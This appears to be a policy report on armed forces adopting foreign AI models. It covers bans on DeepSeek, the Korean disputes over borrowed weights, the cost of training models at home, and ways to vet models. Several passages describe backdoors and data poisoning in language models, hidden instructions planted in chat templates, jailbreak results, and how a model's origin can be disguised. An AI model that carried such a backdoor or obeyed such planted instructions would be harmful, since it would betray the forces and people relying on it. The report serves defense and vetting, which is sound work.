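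Congress could also put a wider ban in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. It has used earlier annual acts to impose restrictions, including a 2019 ban on Huawei equipment. But when the committees published their joint report in late November 2026, none of the report's recommendations had become law.

### Bans in other countries

Most foreign restrictions also concentrate on DeepSeek, and they differ in what they restrict:

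- In South Korea, the foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) attributes this to concerns about data collection and leaks.
- Australia's government told its agencies in the same month to remove DeepSeek products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. The word "products" could include downloaded parameters, so the Australian rule is probably broader than a block on the website.
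- Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek and extended the rule to critical infrastructure.
- Belgium and Italy have prohibited officials from using it, while Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands have imposed narrower limits, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*.

Blocking a website addresses data leaks, but it doesn't stop an engineer from downloading the parameters elsewhere and carrying them in on a drive. These bans show that many governments distrust DeepSeek with their data, but not that they have found its parameters unsafe. The American restrictions also began with blocked access, which the Pentagon's IT agency started on January 28, 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

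China restricts foreign models mainly through registration. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security. In a February 2024 document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers that build on another developer's base model to use one on file with the authorities. The 2023 rules do not cover research or internal use, so they would not have prevented the military researchers behind ChatBIT from using Llama.

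Russia has a broader rule against foreign software. A 2022 presidential decree barred state bodies from using it at important critical-infrastructure sites starting in January 2025. The decree was not written for AI models and doesn't cover every weapon. If Ukraine's account of the V2U drone is right, Russian manufacturers still use publicly available object-detection models from abroad.

### A renamed Qwen model in an Army contract

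In a hypothetical case, an American start-up fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen to summarize technical documents and publishes the result as "Osprey". A defense contractor downloads Osprey, fine-tunes it again on maintenance records and sells it to the Army as "DepotAssist". Alibaba did most of the model's training, but the Army could not tell this from either name.

| American rule | Whose AI it restricts | Does it stop the contractor? |
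|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, outright ban | DeepSeek, High Flyer and related entities | No, unless DeepSeek also helped make the model |
| Section 1532, optional guidance | Any covered company whose AI the Secretary considers a risk | Only if he has issued guidance against Alibaba's AI and Osprey counts as Alibaba's |
| Ban on buying from Section 1260H companies | Alibaba, Baidu and other listed companies | Probably not, because the Army buys from the contractor |
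| Pentagon's supply-chain order | DeepSeek and its affiliates | No |
| DHS order | DeepSeek, and products built with it | No, because it covers neither Qwen nor the Army |

So in November 2026, the contractor may well be breaking no origin rule. The optional guidance is the most likely to apply, but even that is doubtful. Congress used the word "successor" only when defining the AI of DeepSeek and High Flyer. Guidance on Alibaba would therefore cover AI "developed by" Alibaba, and the contractor could argue that the start-up developed Osprey.

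In January 2025 DeepSeek released several models that it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its own R1. If the contractor had downloaded one of these instead, the outright ban would apply because DeepSeek developed it, even if it started from Llama, an American model.

The Army could discover Osprey's origin in several ways, but most depend on the start-up's cooperation. The start-up may have named Qwen on the web page where it published the model. The license may require it to keep Alibaba's copyright notice. The settings file that comes with a model often names the design, and the vocabulary file may match Qwen's. Someone who wanted to hide the origin could edit or delete most of this evidence. A cryptographic hash would not reveal the origin either, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and any change produces a new hash.

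If the Army obtained the parameters, its engineers could compare them with Qwen's. One measure treats the two sets of parameters as long lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated matrices with 4,096 rows and columns should score close to zero, typically within about 1/4,096 if their entries behave like independent random numbers. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, so Osprey's matrices should score close to 1 against Qwen's. But the engineers would need to suspect Qwen or compare Osprey with every popular base model. A developer could also disguise the match by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behavior unchanged. And if the contractor offered DepotAssist only as an online service, the Army would have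 no parameters to compare.

People have caught a renamed Chinese model before. In 2024 a group that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that its code and structure closely matched a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese developers then showed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill their own model had learned from unpublished data. Two of the students apologized and withdrew the model. However, Llama3-V was public and the Chinese developers knew of an unusual skill to test for, while a model inside a military maintenance tool would attract far less scrutiny.

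### Objections about enforcement and cost

Vague wording would make a wider ban hard to enforce. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro (*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*) that the DHS order's language on other companies' products raises significant questions about where software comes from. ITPro took the order to cover any technology built with help from DeepSeek's models. On that reading, an agency might have to remove a payroll program because a programmer once asked DeepSeek to write part of it. A narrower reading would cover only products that contain DeepSeek's parameters. Language models often write training data for other models, so the choice between these readings could affect many products.

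Supporters of a ban can reply that it would be useful even if it couldn't be perfectly enforced. A contractor that knowingly lies to the government about a product risks heavy penalties, so most companies would avoid a banned model. An AI bill of materials would help honest companies that don't know what their suppliers used, if it listed every model in the product, including any embedding models. But neither the ban nor the bill of materials would do much against a supplier that deliberately concealed a model's origin.

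Price is the other common objection to a ban. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and Uren expects American companies to keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees the price gap as a reason for a ban. He told Smalley that companies and utilities always ignore security to get a lower initial cost, which implies that they won't give up Chinese models unless somebody makes them.

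The 30-fold figure is of little use for estimating an armed force's own costs because it compares the prices of online services. Uren notes that the committees did not evaluate the cost of running open-weight models on private computers. A military user who needs to work offline would compare Qwen with an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. Both are free to download, and models of similar size and design need similar hardware. The main drawbacks of a ban would then be any loss in performance and the work of replacing models already in use.

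For language models, the Pentagon would probably lose little at first, since the open base models its contractors name are already American. Image detectors could be a bigger problem, because several popular ones are Chinese, and a team that had to replace a detector's backbone would need to fine-tune and test the detector again.

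## The case for building base models at home

Banning a model does not provide a replacement, so supporters of sovereign models want the state or a domestic firm to train one. Their main security argument is that only the people who control the data, staff and training run can vouch for the model.

### Control over data, staff and training

The numbers that make up a finished model can't be used to fully reconstruct which examples it was trained on, who chose them, or who changed the code during training. The people who train the model can keep a record of this by storing the data and logging every change, and they can run security checks on engineers. Someone who downloads the model has to take the developer's word for all of this.

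*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) calls this record-keeping traceability and describes it as a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The paper argues that commercial base models lack traceability because developers use web data of unknown origin and rely on many workers to label examples and rate answers. A government also has legal powers at home that it lacks abroad. It can inspect a domestic laboratory, question its staff and prosecute an engineer who tampered with a model.

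Control over training makes it possible to vouch for a model, but it is still difficult. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, averaging about three-quarters of a word each. One person reading 250 words a minute, full time, would need about 375,000 years to read them. The developer therefore has to rely on automated filters, and poisoned web pages or a dishonest employee could still get past its checks.

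"Sovereign model" can mean three quite different things:

- **A state-trained model.** Public employees train it on public computers, so the government can see the whole process.
- **A domestic firm's model under contract.** The firm keeps control of the training, and the government knows only what the contract or the law entitles it to know.
- **A narrow military model.** An armed force trains it from random starting values, using only its own data, for one task such as recognizing vehicles.

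### State laboratories and domestic firms

The best-documented state-trained model is Apertus, a civilian model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, all public institutions, released in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The institutions trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and published the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. A military that adopted Apertus could trace far more of how the model was made than it could with Llama or Qwen, but most of the training data still came from the web.

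France relies on a domestic firm. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry awarded a three-year framework agreement to Mistral AI, the country's leading model developer, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). The armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service can all use Mistral's models. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs the agreement. Mistral has promised to deploy its products on France's own infrastructure, according to Marchandon's report for Reuters. AMIAD and Mistral are also jointly researching robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

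This agreement gives France control over where the models run and where its data go. To vouch for the models' origins, the ministry would also need access to Mistral's training records and the right to vet its staff. Without these, the ministry is trusting a French company much as the Pentagon trusts OpenAI.

Some American advocates of domestic models worry mainly about price. Booz Allen (2026), a defense contractor that sells AI services to the US government, wants officials to help American developers compete with cheap Chinese models. It based this recommendation on tests in which Chinese models wrote less secure code, although it said it had no proof that the flaws were deliberate.

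South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete in its program, which has a budget that press reports put at about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million). ETRI, a government research institute, joined one of the teams to work on a model with about 100 billion parameters, but that team was eliminated in the first round. By August 2026 the government had narrowed the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, a start-up, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Segye Ilbo (2026) reported that LG's latest model has 750 billion parameters and that the evaluators credited SK Telecom with trials in defense and several other fields. These trials are weaker evidence of military use than the French agreement.

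The Korean government's main worry seems to be losing access to foreign models. OhmyNews (2026) quotes the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that export controls on AI are becoming a reality, making domestic models more urgent for national security. A domestic model solves the access problem even if nobody checks it for backdoors. In the second round of evaluation, the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmark tests, 35 to expert assessments and 25 to users' opinions. It praised LG for managing risk, but the reported criteria do not mention checking for backdoors.

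### The Korean dispute over borrowed parts

The contest made the ministry decide how much foreign material a model can contain and still count as Korean. The ministry's guidance defined a sovereign model as one that a domestic team had designed and pretrained itself, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. In January 2026, two of the five teams were accused of breaking this rule.

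The first accusation came on January 1, when Seok-hyun Ko, who runs another start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. He had compared the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals between stages of the calculation, and found a similarity of 96.8% in some places (The Asia Business Daily, *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*). The next day Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, at a public session (KoreaTechDesk). The dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*).

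Ko's figure was less telling than it looked. The near-zero cosine similarity of unrelated weight matrices depends on their entries being scattered around zero. Developers, however, normally set LayerNorm parameters to 1 at the start of training, and many stay fairly close to it. Take two independent lists whose entries average 1 and have a standard deviation of $s$. Their expected similarity is about

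$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

If $s$ is 0.18, the result is about 0.97, even though the two lists are unrelated. A similarity score is evidence of shared descent only if the analyst knows what unrelated models would score on the same parameters.

The accusation against Naver, Korea's largest internet company, was correct. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, handles text and uses a vision encoder to read images. Seungwon Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that developers measured a cosine similarity of 99.51% between this encoder and one from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder, which it called a proven component, and said it could substitute its own.

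The ministry eliminated Naver on January 15. In a briefing reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), an official said that borrowing an encoder is common, but that Naver had used the weights "as-is" and frozen, without training them further. However, Naver's own *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) states that the vision encoder stayed unfrozen throughout training, so its parameters could change. A second Naver model, described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), does have a frozen encoder, but that encoder processes sound.

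If the vision encoder was indeed unfrozen, the 99.51% figure shows that further training changed it little. If the original and final weights have the same overall size, the difference between them is about a tenth as large as the original weights. This would not establish whether a backdoor in Qwen's encoder had survived, but it suggests that a developer can truthfully claim to have trained a component further when it is still almost entirely someone else's work.

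Naver described the encoder as an "optic nerve" that merely passes signals to the rest of the model. The encoder contains about 12% of the parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*. That share is not very reassuring for a military buyer, because a backdoor triggered by a visual pattern could sit entirely within the encoder. It could make the model fail to report a tank even if the other 88% of the parameters were Korean.

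Experts disagreed about the ruling. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that a country needs the legal and practical ability to modify and operate a model, but doesn't have to train everything from scratch. That test suits the risk that Alibaba might change its license, but not the risk of backdoors, because the right to modify a model is little help to an owner who doesn't know what to remove. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the ministry, saying the models are meant for critical national infrastructure.

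Naver did not reapply. By June it had trained its own vision encoder of about 637 million parameters, starting from random weights, and was promoting a small model built around it for drones and tactical vehicles. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) argues that defense customers can trust a model only if its developer did not borrow the technology.

A model can inherit a backdoor even if it and its predecessors were all built in Korea. Upstage initialized its second model, Solar Open 2, with 5.69 billion parameters from its first, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). If someone had put a backdoor in the first model, the second might have inherited it, so Upstage has to vouch for both training runs.

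### Narrow models trained only on military data

Khlaaf and colleagues go further and propose that governments assess whether they can develop "military-exclusive" models without building on commercial ones. Their reasons include backdoors and privacy. Commercial models are trained on personal data about civilians, which an adversary could exploit for surveillance and targeting.

They present this as a possibility to investigate, not a proven remedy. They write that a military-exclusive model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its outputs might extract information about the training data. Khlaaf and Myers West returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on risk thresholds, arguing that armed forces should hold base models to the same safety standards as other defense systems.

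A narrow model has a clear security advantage. If an army trains a vehicle detector from scratch on 200,000 of its own pictures, one staff member could look at every picture in about 14 weeks of full-time work, at ten seconds each. The staff might still overlook a subtle trigger, and a dishonest labeler could mislead them, but they would know where all the data came from.

However, a model learns much less from a small dataset. Naver's encoder processed about 30 billion image-text examples during training, counting repeats, or 150,000 times the size of the imaginary army's collection. The army's detector needs to learn far less than a general-purpose encoder, but it would probably perform worse on images with unusual weather, angles or backgrounds than a detector with a pretrained backbone.

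Military records probably contain too little text to train a general-purpose language model from scratch. Those used to fine-tune EdgeRunner 20B contained at most 6.6 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind research published in 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the records would support a model of roughly 330 million parameters, far too small to be a capable general assistant. Building narrow models from scratch makes more sense for radar, sonar and other military sensors, where backbones trained on ordinary photographs are less useful.

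### What the computing would cost

Engineers estimate the cost of training a base model by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes for each token. The forward pass, which produces an output, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the smaller Apertus, therefore needs

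$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 7.2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If each GPU (the type of chip used for training) sustains $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the run takes $1.8\times10^{9}$ GPU-seconds, or 500,000 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary a lot, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a plausible rate for an H100 in 2025, the run would cost $1.5 million.

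Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP, 25 million GPU-hours and $75 million, each 50 times the figure for the smaller model. A modern fighter jet usually costs more, although the computers could be harder to obtain than the money. On 1,000 GPUs at the assumed speed, the run would take almost three years.

Real runs often take longer than the formula predicts. Meta reported using 1.3 million GPU-hours, 2.6 times the estimate, to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. In *Solar Open2 250B*, Upstage reports using 2 million GPU-hours, on newer chips, to train a 250-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. The model is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some parameters for each token, in this case 15 billion. Since $N$ should count only the parameters in use, the formula gives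 about $1.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or 750,000 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Some of the difference may be work outside the main run, which the formula leaves out.

South Korea lent its teams about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and planned to lend about 1,000 in the second. These figures are probably per team, because Upstage's 2 million GPU-hours equal 108 days of continuous use of 768 chips. A mixture-of-experts design makes large models feasible at this scale. By the formula, a 400-billion-parameter model that used 25 billion parameters per token would need about 1.6 million GPU-hours, compared with 25 million if it used all of its parameters for every token.

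The calculation covers one successful run on prepared data. It omits salaries, data collection and cleaning, smaller experiments, failed runs and the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. A hypothetical team of 100 people costing $300,000 each would add $30 million a year, 20 times the computing bill for the small model. Vetting the staff and guarding the computers, the precautions that justify building at home, would add further costs.

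### Weaker models and fewer testers

Most countries that build their own models get weaker ones. The Korean government compared its teams using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several difficult tests. According to OhmyNews, the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world shrank from 19 points in January to 16 in August. But that Korean model, Motif 3, scored 47, and the ministry eliminated its developer in the same round. Gyu-lee Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the remaining teams scored 37, 35 and 31, so the best of them was 26 points behind. Officials have since discussed concentrating their GPUs on a single large model, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). That might narrow the gap, but it would leave the country relying on one company's staff and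 data.

The gap may be much smaller for the compact models that fit in military equipment. In Naver's own tests, its 4-billion-parameter model beat a Qwen model of the same size on visual math problems, 66.6 to 62.8, and lost on reading documents, 92.9 to 95.0. Naver chose the tests, and none measures how well a model detects camouflaged vehicles.

Whether a weaker model is worth accepting depends on how often an enemy could use a backdoor. Suppose that a downloaded detector misses 5% of vehicles normally and 98% when a trigger is in view, and that a clean home-built detector misses 7%. If the trigger appears on a share $q$ of vehicles, the downloaded detector does worse overall when

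$$0.05(1-q) + 0.98q > 0.07$$

On average, the army would miss fewer vehicles with the safer model only if $q$ exceeds about 2%. Below that, it would miss more vehicles every day, even if the downloaded model contained no backdoor. But the average understates the danger of a backdoor, because an enemy would save the trigger for the vehicles and the day that mattered most.

Secrecy also makes a model harder to check. Outsiders discovered Naver's Qwen encoder because Naver had published the weights. If Naver had delivered the model privately to the defense ministry, outsiders would have had no weights to compare with Qwen's. Only a few cleared specialists can examine a classified model, compared with thousands of people for a popular open-weight one, and some of those specialists may work for the developer. A government could publish its military models to attract more testers, but then its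 enemies could study them too.

Home-built models also still depend on foreign data and tools. The HyperCLOVA X Team drew on public web collections and adapted its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from one released by OpenAI. It also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to grade which Korean documents were good enough for training. This is a much weaker dependence than the borrowed encoder, since none of the grader's parameters end up in the finished model. A tampered grader could only let in bad documents or keep out good ones, but the ministry's rule about starting weights would not catch it.

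### How to test whether home-built models are safer

An armed force could run an experiment to measure the value of controlling the training run. A trusted team would secretly plant backdoors in 20 of 40 small training runs, by poisoning data or altering code. The developer's security staff would look for them with full access to the training records, while a second group would have only the finished models. If the developer's staff found 16 of the 20 backdoors and the second group found six, with few false alarms on either side, control would be worth paying for. If both groups found six, the extra access would not have improved detection, and the main benefit of paying for control would be reassurance.

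The computing for all 40 runs of such a trial would cost about $10,000. By the formula above, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 GPU-hours, or $250 at $3 an hour. The results would be better evidence than a developer's nationality, though they might not carry over to a model 400 times larger.

For the full-size model, an auditor could replay parts of the training. They would start from one checkpoint, repeat the next training steps with the logged data and code, and check whether the result matches the following checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. This would expose an engineer who had used unlogged data or edited the weights by hand. The audit would require the exact dataset behind each version of a model, which Naver says it can already reproduce.

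Replaying a random 1% of the 8-billion-parameter run would cost about $15,000, but the auditor would have only about a 1% chance of picking a single short stretch that had been tampered with. Replaying everything would double the computing bill, which is affordable for a $1.5 million run but much less so for a $75 million one. Even a complete replay would reproduce any backdoor that came from a poisoned web page in the logged data, so the auditor would have to search the data as well.

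## The case for vetting every model, whoever made it

A government that trains its own base model still has to search the training data and check the people who handled it. Supporters of vetting think armed forces should examine every model this way, whether it comes from Beijing, Paris or California. They argue that a developer's country is a poor guide to a model's safety, that bans deprive armed forces of useful models, and that American models can contain backdoors too.

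### Why supporters of vetting don't rely on origin

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this case in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast*, which War on the Rocks published on April 1, 2026. He considers Chinese models a serious security risk, but he treats backdoors as a problem with AI in general. He cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish, but American and Chinese developers both collect text from the open web, so an attacker who planted documents there could affect models from either country.

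Some test results do differ sharply by country. Fedasiuk reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried common jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals) on DeepSeek's R1. R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for similar American models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that in another test, a DeepSeek model complied with every hacking and scam request. These results are good evidence of weak safeguards, but not of hidden triggers. A supporter of vetting every model can also point out that CAISI found the weakness by testing, and that the same tests would expose it in an American model.

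Fedasiuk also objects that the government couldn't enforce a ban. Dozens of sites offer DeepSeek and Qwen for download, and a broad ban would also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that nearly 200 start-ups told the administration they depend on Chinese open-weight models. These points are weaker against a purely military ban, because an armed force controls its own computers. The Atlantic Council notes that the government can decline to buy a product without barring private companies from using it.

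CSIS argues that open models could give the Pentagon more choice of suppliers. Training large models is so expensive that a few companies could come to dominate the market, but open models let smaller companies compete by adapting a model they could not afford to train. With a closed model, the Pentagon might also have to certify both the company that sells the application and the model's developer. And if a closed model's performance drifts, other contractors can't examine the parameters to find out why.

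CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and wants the Pentagon to measure the effect on costs. It was arguing against limits on publishing open models, not for using Chinese ones. A military could get much of the benefit from American and European open models alone, so CSIS's argument counts against a ban on Chinese models only where the Chinese model is clearly better or cheaper to run.

### Testing American laboratories with planted poison

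In an essay for the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, Miyazono proposed a $250 million pilot that focuses on American models. A new AI Security Office would hire "red" teams to attack the leading laboratories and "blue" teams to defend them. Red teams would try to slip harmless but detectable poison into training data and to gain access to model weights. Blue teams would try to catch the poison and advise the laboratories on security.

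The office would award 14 contracts of $10 million each to these teams by day 60 and spend another $45 million on secure computing. By day 180, a red team would demonstrate data poisoning on released models. Miyazono cites Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent, a government exercise that exposed weaknesses in military networks and led the government to create a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

The main attraction of this plan is that the red teams would know what they had planted, so the office could count how many attacks the blue teams missed. Ordinary vetting can't produce that count because nobody knows how many backdoors the models contain. The plan is less convincing as a route to certification. Miyazono writes that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents, yet he would give the office's director the power to certify models.

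### Checking a model step by step

To vet DepotAssist, the imaginary maintenance assistant that a contractor built on a renamed version of Qwen, the Army would first ask the contractor for a record of every base model, dataset and round of fine-tuning behind it. The contractor could supply this as an AI bill of materials, if it listed datasets as well as models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recommends tracking the lineage of both.

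The Pentagon has required a limited form of lineage record since September 8, 2026. Its software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If someone found a backdoor in Qwen, the Army could use complete lineage records to find every product built on it. But the records can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has discovered, and they depend on honest suppliers. The Atlantic Council (2025) therefore also recommends "know your supplier" checks on the security practices of the other companies in the supply chain.

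The Army would next check that it had received the right file. A published hash helps, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash. A digital signature is harder to fake. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If each company signed a statement giving the hash of the model it received and of the model it produced, the Army could trace every handover from Alibaba to DepotAssist. These signed statements would expose a swapped file unless the attacker had stolen a key, but like a hash, they would not reveal a backdoor in the developer's original.

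Before opening the file, the Army would check its format. It would prefer safetensors, which stores numbers and a short description of them, to pickle, an older format that can carry executable code. Fedasiuk reports that the security company Protect AI had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. He offers this as evidence of a poisoned supply chain, but a suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious. Such scans also look mainly for dangerous code, not backdoors.

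Even a model file in a safe format can carry malicious instructions in its accompanying text. Fedasiuk describes a weakness, disclosed by Pillar Security in July 2025, that affected 1.5 million model files. It let attackers hide such instructions from most users and security tools by putting them in the template that software wraps around each user's message. Hugging Face declined to classify this as a security issue. A reviewer who knows to look can read a template in minutes, so templates are much easier to check than billions of parameters.

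Engineers would then scan the model's parameters. Some tools look for unusual patterns in the weights, and others search for an input that abruptly changes the model's output. Unlike the earlier checks, these scans can find a backdoor that came from the original developer, even if the Army doesn't know the trigger. But researchers develop the tools mostly on backdoors they planted themselves, and accuracy varies widely between tests. In theory, an attacker can also build some backdoors that no practical test would find. The Army couldn't run these scans at all if the contractor sold DepotAssist only as an online service.

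Behavioral tests should use the finished, fine-tuned model, because that is the version soldiers would rely on and because the contractor's own training data might have added a backdoor. Testers would ask ordinary maintenance questions, then change the dates, place names, languages and vehicle types and look for sudden differences in the answers. They might well find a trigger they could guess, such as the name of a city.

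They would be very unlikely to stumble on an arbitrary one. If the trigger were an exact sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be $10{,}000^5 = 10^{20}$ possibilities. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. Statistics can't close this gap. If a model passes $n$ random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about

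$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.01%. That limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test questions, but an attacker would choose the input deliberately.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for a test system that would work on any contractor's model. The system is meant to simulate network failures and run automated attacks using adversarial prompts (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the Pentagon also wants tests for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Such a system could make it easy to run millions of prompts on each new model. But adversarial prompts mainly test whether an outsider can manipulate a model without a backdoor, so someone would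 have to write separate tests for planted triggers.

Finally, the Army would retest after each update, since new training data or a replacement base model could introduce a backdoor. Testers could ask the old and new versions the same 50,000 questions and read only the answers that had changed in substance. If 2% had changed, they would have 1,000 to read. They would still miss a backdoor present in both versions, or one whose trigger was not in the questions.

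Frequent updates would make retesting a large job. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. If five vendors each issued monthly updates, testers would have to complete 60 rounds a year.

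### What Congress has required

Congress included three vetting provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the same law that banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems. Section 1512 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address malicious model files, tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress required protection against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", though it did not mention backdoors. Congress also asked for a report on the Pentagon's current practices, including the risks from models made by companies in foreign countries of concern.

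Section 1513 requires the Secretary to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and tampering, then make contractors follow it. The law defines the protected technology to include training data and model weights. But the rules will bind only companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, and a developer that publishes a free model has no such agreement. A contractor that downloaded Qwen could secure its own copy perfectly and still have no access to Alibaba's training data.

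Section 1533 comes closest to requiring that models be vetted. It creates a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard assessment framework, including testing procedures and requirements for documenting how a model was developed. The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

| Provision | What is due | Deadline | Public status in late November 2026 |
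|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Department-wide security policy | June 16, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1512 | Report to Congress | August 31, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1513 | Progress update to Congress | June 16, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1513 | Security framework and contract rules | None | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1533 | Assessment team | June 1, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1533 | Lead organizations for AI applications | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
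| Section 1533 | Assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 | Assessment of major systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly confirmed meeting any of the four deadlines that have passed. It may have met them without announcing it, because Congress asked for reports to its committees and did not require publication. In August the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the Section 1512 report as still to come.

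Delays seem likely. Congress wants the Section 1513 framework to build on the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that this certification took years to finalize. The Pentagon suspended its second phase in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner.

The office in charge of the Section 1533 team is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February. The Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. These figures don't directly measure work on Section 1533, but the same office is responsible for both. Lawfare warns that the framework could also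 be less focused on safety than Congress intended, because the Pentagon has set up a board to remove anything that slows down AI.

The definition of a major system also leaves a gap. To count, a system must have at least 500 Pentagon users who rely on it each year and meet other conditions. A target detector with 200 operators would not qualify, even though a backdoor in it could be far more dangerous than one in a maintenance chatbot that could easily qualify.

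Congress may add to these duties. A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Contract templates and allied guidance

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued templates to help its buyers request documentation about language models. The templates include a form for choosing what to request and wording for solicitations and contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk reports that buyers may ask how a vendor trained and evaluated a model, depending on the risk, and that the requirements can extend to subcontractors. The answers could help a vetting team trace a model's lineage.

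However, the Pentagon wrote the templates to enforce President Trump's order against "woke AI". They concern truthfulness and political neutrality in language models, so they don't cover image detectors or hidden triggers. A contractor has 15 business days to respond after the government complains about an output. That deadline may be reasonable for a biased answer, but it offers little protection against a backdoor that an enemy uses once in battle.

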